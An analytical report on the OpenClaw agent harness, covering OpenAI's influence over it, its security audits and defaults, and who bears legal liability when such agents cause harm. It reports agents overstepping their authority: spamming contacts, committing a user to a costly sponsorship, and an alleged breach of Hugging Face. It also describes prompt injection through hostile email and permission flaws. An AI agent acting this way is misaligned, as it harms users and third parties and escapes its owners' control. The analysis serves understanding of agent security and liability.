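An OpenAI employee largely controls the official version of OpenClaw, though OpenAI as a company does not. The employee would have that control even if OpenAI had never funded the foundation. A donor with no staff on the project could give far more money and have much less effect on the code.

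### Who makes the decisions

The foundation is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It has no shareholders and can't pay out profits to the people who run it. Steinberger says it has "sponsors rather than owners". In March, he had told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenClaw would be a "little Switzerland" (Heath, 2026, in *OpenClaw's creator on joining OpenAI and what's next*).

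Some facts support this. In OpenClaw's launch post, the founders list the University of Michigan as the largest donor, ahead of OpenAI. They also name ten full-time staff, six of them engineers, who work for the foundation, not a lab. Red Hat, a business software company, has a team on the project, including a core maintainer, and Tencent has added full-time maintainers. OpenAI couldn't easily turn OpenClaw against its competitors without many of these people noticing.

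But according to the same post, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". The foundation's job is to provide governance and stable funding and to pay people. A non-profit's board normally has the final say, so in principle OpenClaw's board could overrule Steinberger. It is hard to judge whether it would, because the launch post doesn't list its members or voting rules. The investor Dave Morin, who founded Offline Ventures and helped set up the foundation, has described himself as its first external board member. One of the other major donors is Offline Holdings, whose name suggests a link to Morin's firm.

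OpenClaw also hasn't said how much each donor gave. Michigan might have given ten times as much as OpenAI or only slightly more, and free use of OpenAI's models could be worth more than either donation. US charities have to file annual returns that name their directors, so the board's membership should become public in 2027 at the latest. The public versions of those returns generally don't name donors.

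Until then, the better evidence is how the project treats OpenAI's competitors. The setup program in OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, looks for any AI model a new user can already access, including through a Claude subscription or on their own machine. A project that served OpenAI's interests would probably have steered people to ChatGPT. OpenClaw uses part of OpenAI's Codex harness by default, but only when the user has chosen an OpenAI model.

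The arrangement will be harder to sustain when OpenAI's interests conflict with OpenClaw's. By August OpenAI was testing a mode in which Codex would keep working until the user put it "to sleep" and would create follow-up tasks for itself, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026). In September it launched dots, its own always-on assistant, so Steinberger's employer now competes with the project he leads. OpenAI could slow OpenClaw down without breaking any promise by giving him more work elsewhere. Steinberger wrote in February that OpenAI had made "strong commitments" to let him spend time on OpenClaw, but he didn't publish them.

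The foundation's supporters can fairly reply that people can fork the project and develop it separately. A fork would start with working software, but without OpenClaw's name, its paid staff, or the cloud companies that run its tests. The threat of a fork is credible if OpenAI does something outrageous, but probably not if it only neglects the project a little.

### What each side gained and gave up

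By hiring Steinberger, OpenAI gained a developer who had built something its own teams hadn't. It also gained what he had learned from hundreds of thousands of strangers using an agent with almost no restrictions. He knew much more than outsiders did about what people did with it, where they got stuck and which attacks they ran into. Evidence of demand alone wouldn't have justified hiring him, because everyone could already see that people wanted such a tool.

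OpenAI also has influence over a very popular harness that doesn't carry its name. If an OpenClaw agent leaks a mailbox, reporters will probably put OpenClaw's name in the headline. That separation is useful to OpenAI, which in 2025 required people to watch its own agent whenever it handled their email. Steinberger could keep improving a tool with looser defaults than OpenAI allowed in its own products at the time.

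OpenAI gave up exclusive use of OpenClaw. Microsoft has built a product on it, NVIDIA bundles it with its own models, and Tencent offers a version in China, so all three benefit from work that OpenAI pays for. OpenAI might still gain more than it gives up, since people who run agents all day buy a lot of model usage, and OpenClaw lets them buy it from OpenAI. OpenAI would not have had this benefit if Steinberger had joined Meta and directed the project from there.

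The project's most obvious gain was money. Steinberger had been running it at a loss and handling most of the releases alone. By version 2.0, the project could handle far more work. OpenClaw counted 933 contributors to that version, 569 of them new. OpenAI was not solely responsible for this growth, because other companies also donated staff and services.

The project also lost some of its claim to be neutral. According to the notes on the April talk, the foundation was meant partly to counter the idea that OpenAI had "bought OpenClaw". Steinberger gave up the chance to build a company around OpenClaw, though he had already said he didn't want to.

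### Anthropic and the name

Anthropic might have seemed a more natural home for OpenClaw than OpenAI, because the first prototype ran on Claude Code and an early name, Clawdbot, was a pun on Claude. In the code history that Willison extracted, the name Clawdbot appears on 4 January 2026, changes to Moltbot on 27 January, and becomes OpenClaw three days later. Anthropic had sent a trademark complaint about the name Clawdbot, according to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents. Steinberger dropped "Moltbot" by choice because he thought it "never quite rolled off the tongue".

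Steinberger told Fridman that during the first change, scammers promoting cryptocurrency took over his old account names within seconds of his giving them up. He nearly deleted the project at that point.

Anthropic had an ordinary commercial reason to complain about the name Clawdbot, because a company that lets others use names close to its own can find it harder to defend its trademark later. Someone who connected Clawdbot to Claude could also easily have believed that Anthropic made both. Anthropic had good reason to avoid that impression, since the tool ran without a sandbox and had access to the user's whole machine. The complaint came just as the project was becoming famous, which fits both motives.

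The new name reduced the confusion, but the tool was just as dangerous. On 30 January, OpenClaw had essentially the same code and settings as Clawdbot had a few days earlier, and many users still ran it on Claude. Anthropic had distanced its brand from the tool while still selling the model that powered it, which left the company with little say in OpenClaw's defaults. Its main contribution to users' safety was a model that resisted prompt injection better than most.

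OpenAI also kept its brand off the product, but it employed the developer who could change OpenClaw's default settings. If close ties to a lab make an open agent tool safer, OpenClaw's safety record should have improved after February.

### Finding and fixing flaws

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, March 2026) called agents like OpenClaw "insecure by default" because they read untrusted text, act without supervision, accept add-ons, and have privileged access to the system, all within a single loop. These are features of the design, so fixing individual bugs doesn't remove them.

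OpenAI's support has mostly gone into finding bugs. The project certainly needed help with that. In a post about security on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger counted 1,309 reports of security flaws between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day:

| Reports by 30 April | All | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 |
| Confirmed and published | 535 | 14 |
| Closed as invalid | 746 | 95 |

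Well over half of the reports were invalid, and the most alarming ones were the least reliable. Steinberger's examples include people who reported that the agent runs commands, which is its purpose. Even so, 535 real flaws in under four months is a lot for a program that can read someone's mail. The maintainers decide which reports are valid by comparing them with their own description of what OpenClaw should do. If an agent follows instructions in a hostile email and runs a command that deletes the user's files, a maintainer could reasonably conclude that the code worked as designed.

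OpenAI gave the project Codex Security, which uses a model to look for flaws. OpenAI says it can scan a whole codebase or a single change, check reports from elsewhere, and draft patches for people to review. The maintainers use it alongside older scanners to catch weak code before they accept it. This matters more as the project grows, because no small team could carefully read the over 16,000 proposed changes in OpenClaw 2.0, roughly 300 a day.

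Steinberger wrote that incoming reports had dropped significantly as the team hardened the system. They may also have dropped because researchers who wanted a quick success had moved on, or because the maintainers had published clearer rules about what counts as a flaw. The fixes are better evidence of the hardening than the drop in reports. They addressed faulty authentication, ways around the sandbox and mistakes in the approval process, and the team accepted that some of them would take features away from ordinary users.

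### The Trail of Bits audit

OpenAI also arranged the most thorough outside check of the code. In June 2026 it launched a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits to help maintainers of important open-source software. OpenAI's models search for flaws, and security engineers review the results so that maintainers don't have to sort through false alarms, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). In its first week, the programme found hundreds of bugs and produced 64 proposed fixes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

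The audit of OpenClaw confirmed 24 vulnerabilities: 2 of high severity, 16 medium and 6 low, with none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the project has fixed all the actionable ones. Most of the recurring problems involved permissions:

- Permissions didn't always carry over from one step of a request to the next. An agent allowed only to read a calendar might, for example, pass the job to a helper that could also edit it.
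- The code sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule about one name could miss the others.
- The harness sometimes checked one file or action and then used a different one.
- Long-running tasks could keep access after the owner had withdrawn it.

These flaws are harder to find than an open web page, and they matter a lot for an agent that runs for hours, because someone who cuts off its access needs it to stop immediately. The audit is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's support made the code safer in ways users would probably never have managed on their own.

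The audit doesn't show that OpenClaw is safe to connect to a mailbox. This kind of audit looks for places where the software breaks its own rules, and an agent can follow instructions in a hostile email without breaking any of them if it stays within its permissions. The result also applies only to the code the auditors examined, and about half of all the changes ever accepted into OpenClaw arrived with version 2.0.

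Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in the programme, so the audit was less independent than one the foundation commissioned and paid for itself would have been. But the firm described the problems specifically enough for them to be fixed, which matters more here than who paid for the audit.

### Defaults in OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw's default settings improved less than its code. OpenClaw 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code, but left it off unless the user turns it on. It also added a store for passwords and keys, but doesn't encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. Anyone who obtains the files may be able to read the passwords and keys.

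One default did get stricter. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the installer now stops before changing anything if the installation would expose OpenClaw on a network without authentication. This addresses the simplest failure of the first months, control pages left open to the internet. The change doesn't inconvenience careful users, which probably made it an easy decision.

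Turning on the sandbox by default would have a greater downside, because a sandboxed agent might not find the right file or program, and a newcomer could conclude that OpenClaw doesn't work. OpenClaw's maintainers have made the same choice for approvals, where "auto mode" is opt-in, according to OpenClaw's blog. This mode applies fixed rules to each command, sends low-risk commands that the rules don't cover to a reviewer, and keeps a person involved.

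Meanwhile the project began work on 2.0 by making installation much easier. The new setup postpones most configuration so that people can start talking to their agent sooner. In March Steinberger was deliberately keeping installation awkward to slow beginners down. Five months later he removed much of that barrier while the sandbox was still off.

Easier installation could cancel out the benefit of the security work by attracting more users. If fixes halve the number of incidents per user but the number of users triples, total incidents rise by half. OpenAI's money and models support both kinds of work, and a donor would find it hard to pay for one without helping the other. The audit is the closest OpenAI came to supporting security alone.

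Steinberger has a reasonable defence of the defaults. He argues that OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent, and that groups should give each person or team separate agents and turn on the sandbox. He objected on these grounds to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which he says 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He is right that the researchers disabled guardrails, and they also gave the agents administrator rights, so they weren't testing the default setup. But he also complained that they ran the agents without a sandbox, which is the default.

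The rule of one person per agent protects that person from other users, but not from a stranger's email, which can reach the agent even if the stranger has no account. People also ignore the rule. United Nations University warned that OpenClaw's default session mode puts all conversations into one shared context, so people who share an installation can see one another's files and keys. Version 2.0 then added sessions that several people can share, although its makers say the sharing controls aren't a security boundary.

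A fair test of progress would be to run the same attacks with the same model against the default settings of a January version of OpenClaw and of 2.0. Wei and colleagues' tests could be a starting point, but they compared models and harnesses, not versions of OpenClaw. Without a comparison between versions, it seems likely that OpenClaw's code is now harder to break into, but it is much less clear that an ordinary user's agent is harder to fool.

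### A safer edition for companies

Companies asked for stronger protections than individuals did. On 29 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched dots, the foundation announced a separate edition for organisations. Lin (2026) explains in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that most IT departments ban tools like OpenClaw by default because there is no common standard for security and governance. The new edition puts hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, and adds sandboxing, reviews by a language model and detailed permissions. It also keeps groups of users apart, which the ordinary version doesn't.

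OpenAI started OpenClaw Enterprise internally, then donated it to the foundation. Red Hat and NVIDIA have since helped to develop it. Organisations can use it for free and replace the model, the harness or the sandbox with another supplier's. This is probably the clearest case of OpenAI's support producing security features that competitors can also use. OpenAI also stood to benefit, since it needed a way to run such agents among its own staff.

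Lin describes the edition as suitable for internal pilots, with version 1.0 due later in 2026. It's designed for organisations that have people to install and run it on their own servers. A retired person who got OpenClaw from an engineer at a public event is unlikely to set up a system like that to answer email.

### How OpenAI runs such agents itself

OpenAI uses OpenClaw agents inside the company and gives some of them a lot of freedom. Lin quotes RJ Marsan, an OpenAI engineer, on an agent called Androidclaw that helps a team working on OpenAI's software. When somebody reports a broken build, the agent finds the change responsible and can quickly fix it. In at least one case it published the fix with video evidence and merged it into the code. Marsan called this "kinda game changing". His account is that of one enthusiastic user on the project's own blog, but it shows that OpenAI's staff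 accept agents with broad access to important systems.

They run those agents under much tighter control than OpenClaw applies by default. In November 2026 OpenAI described five protections that it combines for persistent agents. An ordinary installation of 2.0 compares roughly as follows:

| Protection | At OpenAI | In an ordinary installation |
|---|---|---|
| Control service, which manages the agents and their limits | Trusted services that OpenAI runs | A Gateway on the user's own machine |
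| Sandbox | Codex's sandbox | Available, but off by default |
| Review of actions | Automatic review | Available, but the user has to turn it on |
| Identity | An identity for the agent itself | Often the user's own accounts |
| Monitoring | Part of the setup | Tools exist, but the user has to set them up and look at the results |

Most of the parts in the right-hand column exist. OpenClaw's documentation describes separating a trusted Gateway from untrusted work as an advantage over other harnesses, which often hold credentials and run commands in the same process. But if the sandbox is off and the agent runs commands with the user's own permissions on the same machine, the separation protects much less than it could.

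People who run OpenClaw with one of OpenAI's models are somewhat better protected. Their requests run through the Codex harness, and Steinberger wrote that they can use its controls, including one called Guardian that checks individual actions. OpenAI has therefore passed some of its own protections on to the public, but people who use another lab's model don't get them from OpenAI and may not get an equivalent.

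Giving an agent its own account is the hardest protection to copy at home. If an agent at OpenAI has its own account, administrators can see what it did and shut it off without locking out an employee. A personal assistant with a separate address would lose much of its usefulness, which comes largely from sending mail as its owner.

The two kinds of agent also read different text. An internal agent like Androidclaw works mostly with colleagues' messages and the company's code, while a home assistant reads mail from anyone who knows the address. The home user therefore faces more hostile text with fewer protections and no security team to call. OpenAI's engineers can reasonably conclude from their own experience that a well-contained OpenClaw agent is worth the risk, but that experience is weak evidence about the risk to someone who installs 2.0 on a laptop and accepts the defaults.

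## Who is legally responsible when a lab hires or funds

Suppose Anna runs OpenClaw on her laptop with its default settings and one of OpenAI's models. She asks the agent to send some papers to her insurer. It attaches a letter in which her friend Ben describes his medical treatment, picks the wrong address and sends everything to a stranger. The stranger knows Ben's future employer, who hears about the illness and withdraws his job offer. Ben has never used an agent or agreed to anyone's terms.

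Ben could try to claim from Anna, Steinberger, the foundation or OpenAI. OpenAI is involved as a donor, as Steinberger's employer and as the supplier of the model. No court is known to have ruled on harm caused by OpenClaw, and no lawsuit over it seems to have become public by early December 2026. Most of the general rules are settled, but how they apply to an open agent tool is still largely open to argument.

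The example is plausible. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, and that it then sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife and spammed random contacts.

### Why a leaked letter is hard to sue over

In the United States, Ben would probably sue for negligence. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim money in a civil court. To prove negligence, Ben has to show that someone owed him a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and harmed him as a result.

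Duty is already a problem for Ben, whose harms are a lost job offer and distress. People have a general duty not to injure others physically through carelessness, but they have a duty not to cause purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was negligent, and concludes that nobody would be liable under existing negligence doctrine.

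Some courts have let customers sue companies that lost their data, but Ben gave his letter to Anna, not to a company. The tort of publicising private facts generally requires disclosure to the public or a large group, and this letter went to one person. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person took them. Even that might not help Ben, because sending a letter to the wrong address is usually just a mistake.

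Suppose the letter also gives Ben's new address, and the stranger is his violent former partner, who finds and injures him. Ordinary negligence law covers physical injury, so it now matters who was careless.

### Anna, who ran the agent

Anna is the most obvious person to sue. California makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the California Legislature's analysis of bill AB 316. Ben could argue that Anna gave an agent access to other people's letters and let it send mail without her approval.

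AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Ben still has to prove negligence, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

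It's less clear how much care a court would expect from Anna. A Lawfare article argues that users should bear more responsibility when they are better able to make informed decisions about using a system. On that view, a security engineer who turned off approvals would be more at fault than a beginner who never knew they existed. OpenClaw's defaults would help Anna, since she only failed to add a safeguard rather than removing one.

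Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts look for the point at which an agent went beyond the task its user had authorised. In one case, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but not to commit him to a payment like that. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

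Anna authorised her agent to send papers to her insurer, but it never showed her the letter or the address. Under Yao's approach, this would probably move some responsibility from Anna to whoever built the agent. Yao would also have courts rely on the agent's log of the interaction. OpenClaw keeps its records on the user's machine, so Ben's best evidence might be on Anna's laptop.

This proposal is not law. Even if Ben won against Anna, she might be unable to pay (the judgment-proof problem again), so he has a practical reason to look for a defendant with more money.

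### Steinberger and the MIT licence

Ben could argue that a careful developer would have made the agent ask before sending an attachment to a new address. Steinberger could reply that he warned users, that approvals were available, and that Anna chose to connect her mailbox. A court would have to decide whether Steinberger owed Ben a duty and whether the defaults were unreasonable, and no precedent about a tool like this settles either point.

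Causation may be harder to prove, because a leak can have several causes at once. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes this as a "many hands" problem. Anna may also have changed the code. Ben would have to show that OpenClaw was running when the injury happened and that Steinberger's choice of defaults contributed to it.

The MIT licence provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and disclaims the authors' liability for claims arising from its use, whether in contract, tort or otherwise. Claw Times reports that when a user asked Steinberger for a refund after OpenClaw put wrong figures into confidential board documents, he offered to return the $0 the user had paid.

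The disclaimer could defeat many of Anna's claims, although courts often refuse to enforce such terms when a defendant was grossly negligent. It doesn't bind Ben, because a contract or licence generally can't take away the rights of someone who never accepted it. This is one of the most settled points in the example. The disclaimer could still matter if Anna pays Ben and then asks Steinberger to share the cost, because Steinberger can cite it against her.

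### Whether free software is a product

Ben could also bring a products liability claim. A business that sells or distributes a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes, in some cases without proof of carelessness. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, and a federal court in Florida did the same for Character.AI's chatbot. In 2023, a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products.

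Even if OpenClaw is a product, this kind of liability usually requires a commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks an open-source release almost certainly falls outside it if there is no commercial motive, but that the question is arguable if there is one. A company has such a motive if it gives something away to increase demand for something else it sells. A free harness can increase demand for a lab's models, since the harness needs a model every time it runs.

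When Steinberger published the code in November 2025, he had no model to sell and was losing money on the project, so he has a strong argument that he wasn't distributing it commercially. OpenAI would have had a much weaker argument if it had published the same code, because people who ran it all day would have bought a lot of model use from OpenAI.

The foundation falls in between. It gives the software away and has no model of its own, but several of its supporters sell models or products that work with OpenClaw. Ben could argue that it distributes the harness for their commercial benefit. The foundation could answer that its largest donor is a university, and that OpenClaw works with models from any lab, including free ones. The foundation's argument seems stronger, but no court has decided the question.

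None of this affects ordinary negligence, which can apply to free software. Most US states have also abolished or limited the rule that protected charities from being sued. The foundation publishes the official version and employs people to maintain it, so Ben could ask whether it took reasonable care over the defaults. A court may expect more of the foundation because it has received far more reports of flaws than a lone developer would have had in the first weeks.

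Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability can discourage developers from looking for risks or disclosing them, because investigating a risk creates records that a victim's lawyers can later use. OpenClaw's maintainers have still published reports of hundreds of confirmed flaws, which help users but would also help Ben's lawyers.

### OpenAI as a donor

Giving money to a project doesn't normally make a donor liable for what the project does. There is an exception for helping someone else do wrong. As Yao explains, section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers a person who gives substantial assistance or encouragement to another's breach of duty. (Restatements are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute. They aren't statutes, but courts often follow them.)

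This kind of liability also generally requires the helper to know that the other party is breaching a duty. OpenAI knows that OpenClaw carries risks, but making a general donation is very different from knowingly helping the foundation to be careless towards people like Ben. He'd have a better case if OpenAI had paid for a feature that sent attachments without approval after its own staff had warned that this was unreasonably dangerous, but nothing public suggests that it did.

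### OpenAI's security work

OpenAI has also given the project a security scanner and arranged an audit. Someone who takes on safety work for one party, even for free, can owe a duty to others whom the work is meant to protect. The Kansas case *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS* quotes this rule, which is section 324A of the same Restatement.

California has adopted section 324A too. According to Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant*, a claimant there has to prove five things. Suppose the audit had missed a flaw in OpenClaw's permissions, and that flaw let the agent send out Ben's address:

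1. OpenAI undertook to provide a service to someone else. The audit probably qualifies, although Kansas courts require a defendant to have assumed an obligation or intended to benefit another, which is more than simply acting.
2. OpenAI should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect third parties. Ben could say that an agent with access to a mailbox obviously endangers the people who write to its owner.
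3. OpenAI did the work carelessly. Missing a flaw isn't necessarily careless, since no audit finds everything.
4. The carelessness led to physical harm. Ben's injury counts, but a lost job offer wouldn't.
5. The carelessness increased the risk, or OpenAI had taken over a duty that the foundation owed to Ben, or someone relied on the work.

The last step is probably the hardest, because an audit that misses a flaw normally leaves the danger unchanged. Ben would have a stronger claim if the foundation had cancelled another audit because it trusted OpenAI's, or if OpenAI had agreed to take over the foundation's security.

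The rule applies to outside experts. The law firm Severson describes a California case in which a safety consultant hired by an employer owed a duty to the employer's workers, even though the consultant hadn't taken over all of the employer's safety obligations. But courts don't seem to have applied the rule to a company that helps an open-source project for free. The rule also wouldn't help in the original example, where the model picked the wrong address and the code had no flaw for an auditor to find.

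This creates an awkward incentive, because a lab that provides funding but does nothing about security is a little safer from this claim than one that also helps find flaws. The difference is probably too small to deter a lab from useful security work, particularly as good audits prevent some of the injuries that lead to lawsuits.

### OpenAI as Steinberger's employer

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, the delivery company has to pay. It generally wouldn't have to if the driver had taken the van on a weekend trip. OpenAI would therefore be liable for Steinberger's carelessness only if he had committed a tort and his work on OpenClaw was part of his job.

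The closest case on paying someone to work for another organisation is the Fourth Circuit's *In re Estate of Alvarez v. Rockefeller Foundation* (2024), though it concerns far worse conduct. In 1947 the Rockefeller Foundation assigned one of its officers, Fred Soper, to the Pan-American Sanitary Bureau, and it kept paying his salary until January 1948. The Bureau was connected with experiments in Guatemala that exposed people to sexually transmitted diseases without their consent, and victims and their families sued Rockefeller. The court ruled that paying Soper's salary wasn't enough to make him Rockefeller's agent at the Bureau. There was no sign that Rockefeller directed his work there, and the Bureau's constitution prohibited him from taking outside instructions.

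A person can serve two employers at once, so Steinberger could be working for both OpenAI and the foundation when he makes decisions about OpenClaw, even though OpenAI could compare itself to Rockefeller and argue that he is working for the foundation. *Brief of Amica Curiae Professor Deborah A. DeMott in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (DeMott, 2025) cites an old illustration in which a chauffeur shared by two men injures someone while taking one man's suit to the tailor. The Restatement treats him as the servant of both. DeMott was supporting one side in a lawsuit, but the Fourth Circuit also accepted in the Rockefeller case that an agent can have two principals.

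Control is usually decisive, and some of the facts about it aren't public:

| Question | Points towards OpenAI | Points away from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays Steinberger? | OpenAI employs him | Wages alone aren't enough |
| Who directs his work on OpenClaw? | He also leads a team at OpenAI, which may influence his priorities | He makes the technical decisions himself, and the foundation is a separate body |
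| Who benefits? | OpenAI sells model use to OpenClaw users and uses OpenClaw internally | Competitors and the public benefit as well |
| What did they agree? | Steinberger says OpenAI promised him time for the project | Neither side has published the terms |

If OpenAI agreed to let Ben spend part of his paid time on OpenClaw, he could argue that the work was part of his job. OpenAI could say it only allowed him to keep an outside project. The foundation could strengthen OpenAI's defence by adopting a rule like the Bureau's, under which nobody working on OpenClaw may take instructions from a donor or another employer. The rule would also make the project more independent if people followed it.

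If a change Steinberger made in April, before the foundation launched, injured someone, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that he was working for another employer when he made it, though it could still argue that he was working for himself.

### OpenAI as the supplier of the model

OpenAI probably faces more legal risk as the supplier of the model than as a donor or employer, because its model selected the letter and the address. Ben could claim that OpenAI trained, tested or monitored the model carelessly, and he wouldn't need to show that OpenAI controlled the foundation.

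AB 316 applies most clearly to this role. It defines AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. A language model easily fits this definition, but a harness without a model arguably doesn't. Steinberger could therefore argue that he developed ordinary software, and Ben could reply that OpenClaw only works as part of an AI system.

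A pending lawsuit may test the law. On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and relies on AB 316 to block the argument that the agents acted by themselves. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit."

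The lawsuit would be only a partial guide for Ben, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents in that case, while Anna ran the agent that sent the letter. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

OpenAI's best defence is probably that other people decided what the agent could access and whether it needed approval before acting. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that courts can divide responsibility among a model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent and the user. Hiring Steinberger may weaken this defence. The law often treats what employees learn in their jobs as known to their employer, and few people know more than Steinberger about how OpenClaw users set up their agents.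 OpenAI would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen an agent sending mail without approval.

California's rules for dividing damages also make a rich defendant more attractive to sue. Any defendant at fault may have to pay all of the economic losses, but a negligent defendant pays only its own share of the other damages. Suppose Ben has $100,000 in medical bills and lost earnings, and a jury awards another $200,000 for pain and distress. The jury puts 50% of the fault on the attacker, 30% on Anna and 20% on OpenAI, and only OpenAI can pay. OpenAI would owe the full $100,000 plus 20% of the $200,000, for a total of $140,000, compared with $60,000 if it owed only 20% of all the damages.

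A supplier is also easier to identify if it runs the model on its own servers. OpenAI can have records of the requests, whereas a victim may never find out which open-weight model an attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to release the weights, which is riskier but makes causation harder to prove. Under negligence, a lab that released a dangerous model's weights without good reason would at least risk a court finding it careless.

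### What changes in Europe

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, covers some of these roles. It sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the European market. The Act places the heaviest duties on manufacturers and creates a category with lighter duties, the "open-source software steward". A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for particular open-source software intended for commercial use and helps to keep it viable.

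A steward must have a documented security policy, encourage developers to report and fix vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report some vulnerabilities and incidents, depending on how involved it is in development and whether its own systems are affected. It doesn't have to certify the software, and the authorities can't fine it for breaking the Act. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Most other rules, including the article on stewards, apply from 11 December 2027 under the adopted text.

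The foundation fits the description of a steward quite well, because it gives OpenClaw long-term support and companies use the software commercially. The Act's explanatory text says that money or code from manufacturers doesn't by itself make an open-source project commercial, and that development by a non-profit isn't commercial if all its earnings after costs go to non-profit aims. So support from companies that sell models probably doesn't make the foundation a manufacturer, but charging for OpenClaw to make a profit could.

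The new Product Liability Directive, also adopted in October 2024, is due to apply to products that reach the European market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It expressly covers software, while American courts have not yet settled whether product liability does. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, so some details may differ between countries.

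The two laws would probably treat the parties like this:

| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation, giving OpenClaw away | Steward | Excluded |
| A company that builds OpenClaw into a product it sells | Manufacturer | Liable for defects, including those in OpenClaw's code |
| OpenAI, as a donor only | No specific role | No liability for the donation |
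| OpenAI, selling access to a model | Mostly outside, if the model is a separate online service | Covered as a supplier of software |
| OpenAI, if it had published OpenClaw itself to sell model use | Probably a manufacturer | Probably covered |

The last row shows how much the publisher's identity can matter. One example of commercial activity in the Cyber Resilience Act's explanatory text is a software platform that a company uses to make money from other services. A free harness that brings customers to its publisher's model looks a lot like that. OpenAI could therefore be a manufacturer if it published the harness, while the foundation would be a steward that the authorities can't fine, even if the code and defaults were the same. These are readings of the texts as adopted, and courts haven't tested them on an agent tool.

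The directive also doesn't cover harm Anna caused by using the agent carelessly, because it concerns defective products. According to Agent Liability, a website on the subject, the business that deploys an agent will probably be the first to be held liable, and the model's maker can only sometimes be held liable too.

Ben's original complaint would be weak under the directive too. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. According to its explanatory text, an invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself. The directive can therefore cover the loss if an agent wipes a private mailbox, but it may not cover a leak of the mailbox's contents.

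Europe's data protection law would be a better route for Ben because it allows compensation for distress. But it exempts purely personal or household activity, which could include Anna's use of the agent. If it did, Ben would have to show that a company in the chain had broken its own data protection duties.

Where the Product Liability Directive applies, manufacturers can't use a licence to avoid liability to injured people. The foundation's main protection in Europe is therefore that it doesn't supply OpenClaw commercially, not the MIT disclaimer.

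### Whether this is a way to avoid liability

A cynic might think that OpenAI funds an independent project so that someone else is responsible when it goes wrong. The economists Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied whether the threat of lawsuits had encouraged companies in hazardous industries to leave dangerous work to small firms. Cancer can appear decades after a worker is exposed to a chemical. By then a small firm may have paid out its profits and closed, whereas a large one would still be there to sue.

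They compared how the number of small firms changed across industries between 1967 and 1980, using workers' exposure to carcinogens as a measure of possible future liability. They estimated that the incentive to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20%.

That is a large effect, but small firms may have multiplied in hazardous industries for other reasons, such as cheaper labour, new technology or regulations that exempted small employers. A count of firms also can't show that a particular company moved its dangerous work elsewhere, or that the new firms had more accidents.

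Later evidence on a related point is stronger. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. After the ruling, toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at affected subsidiaries compared with unaffected ones, seemingly because they spent less on pollution control, not because they produced more. So companies do seem to take less care when somebody else may bear the cost, even if they don't reorganise to shift it.

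OpenAI's support for OpenClaw resembles this pattern in one respect. A foundation with presumably far fewer assets than OpenAI publishes the risky tool, while OpenAI earns money when people use it. If an injured person can recover damages only from the foundation, OpenAI gets some of the benefit without paying for the harm.

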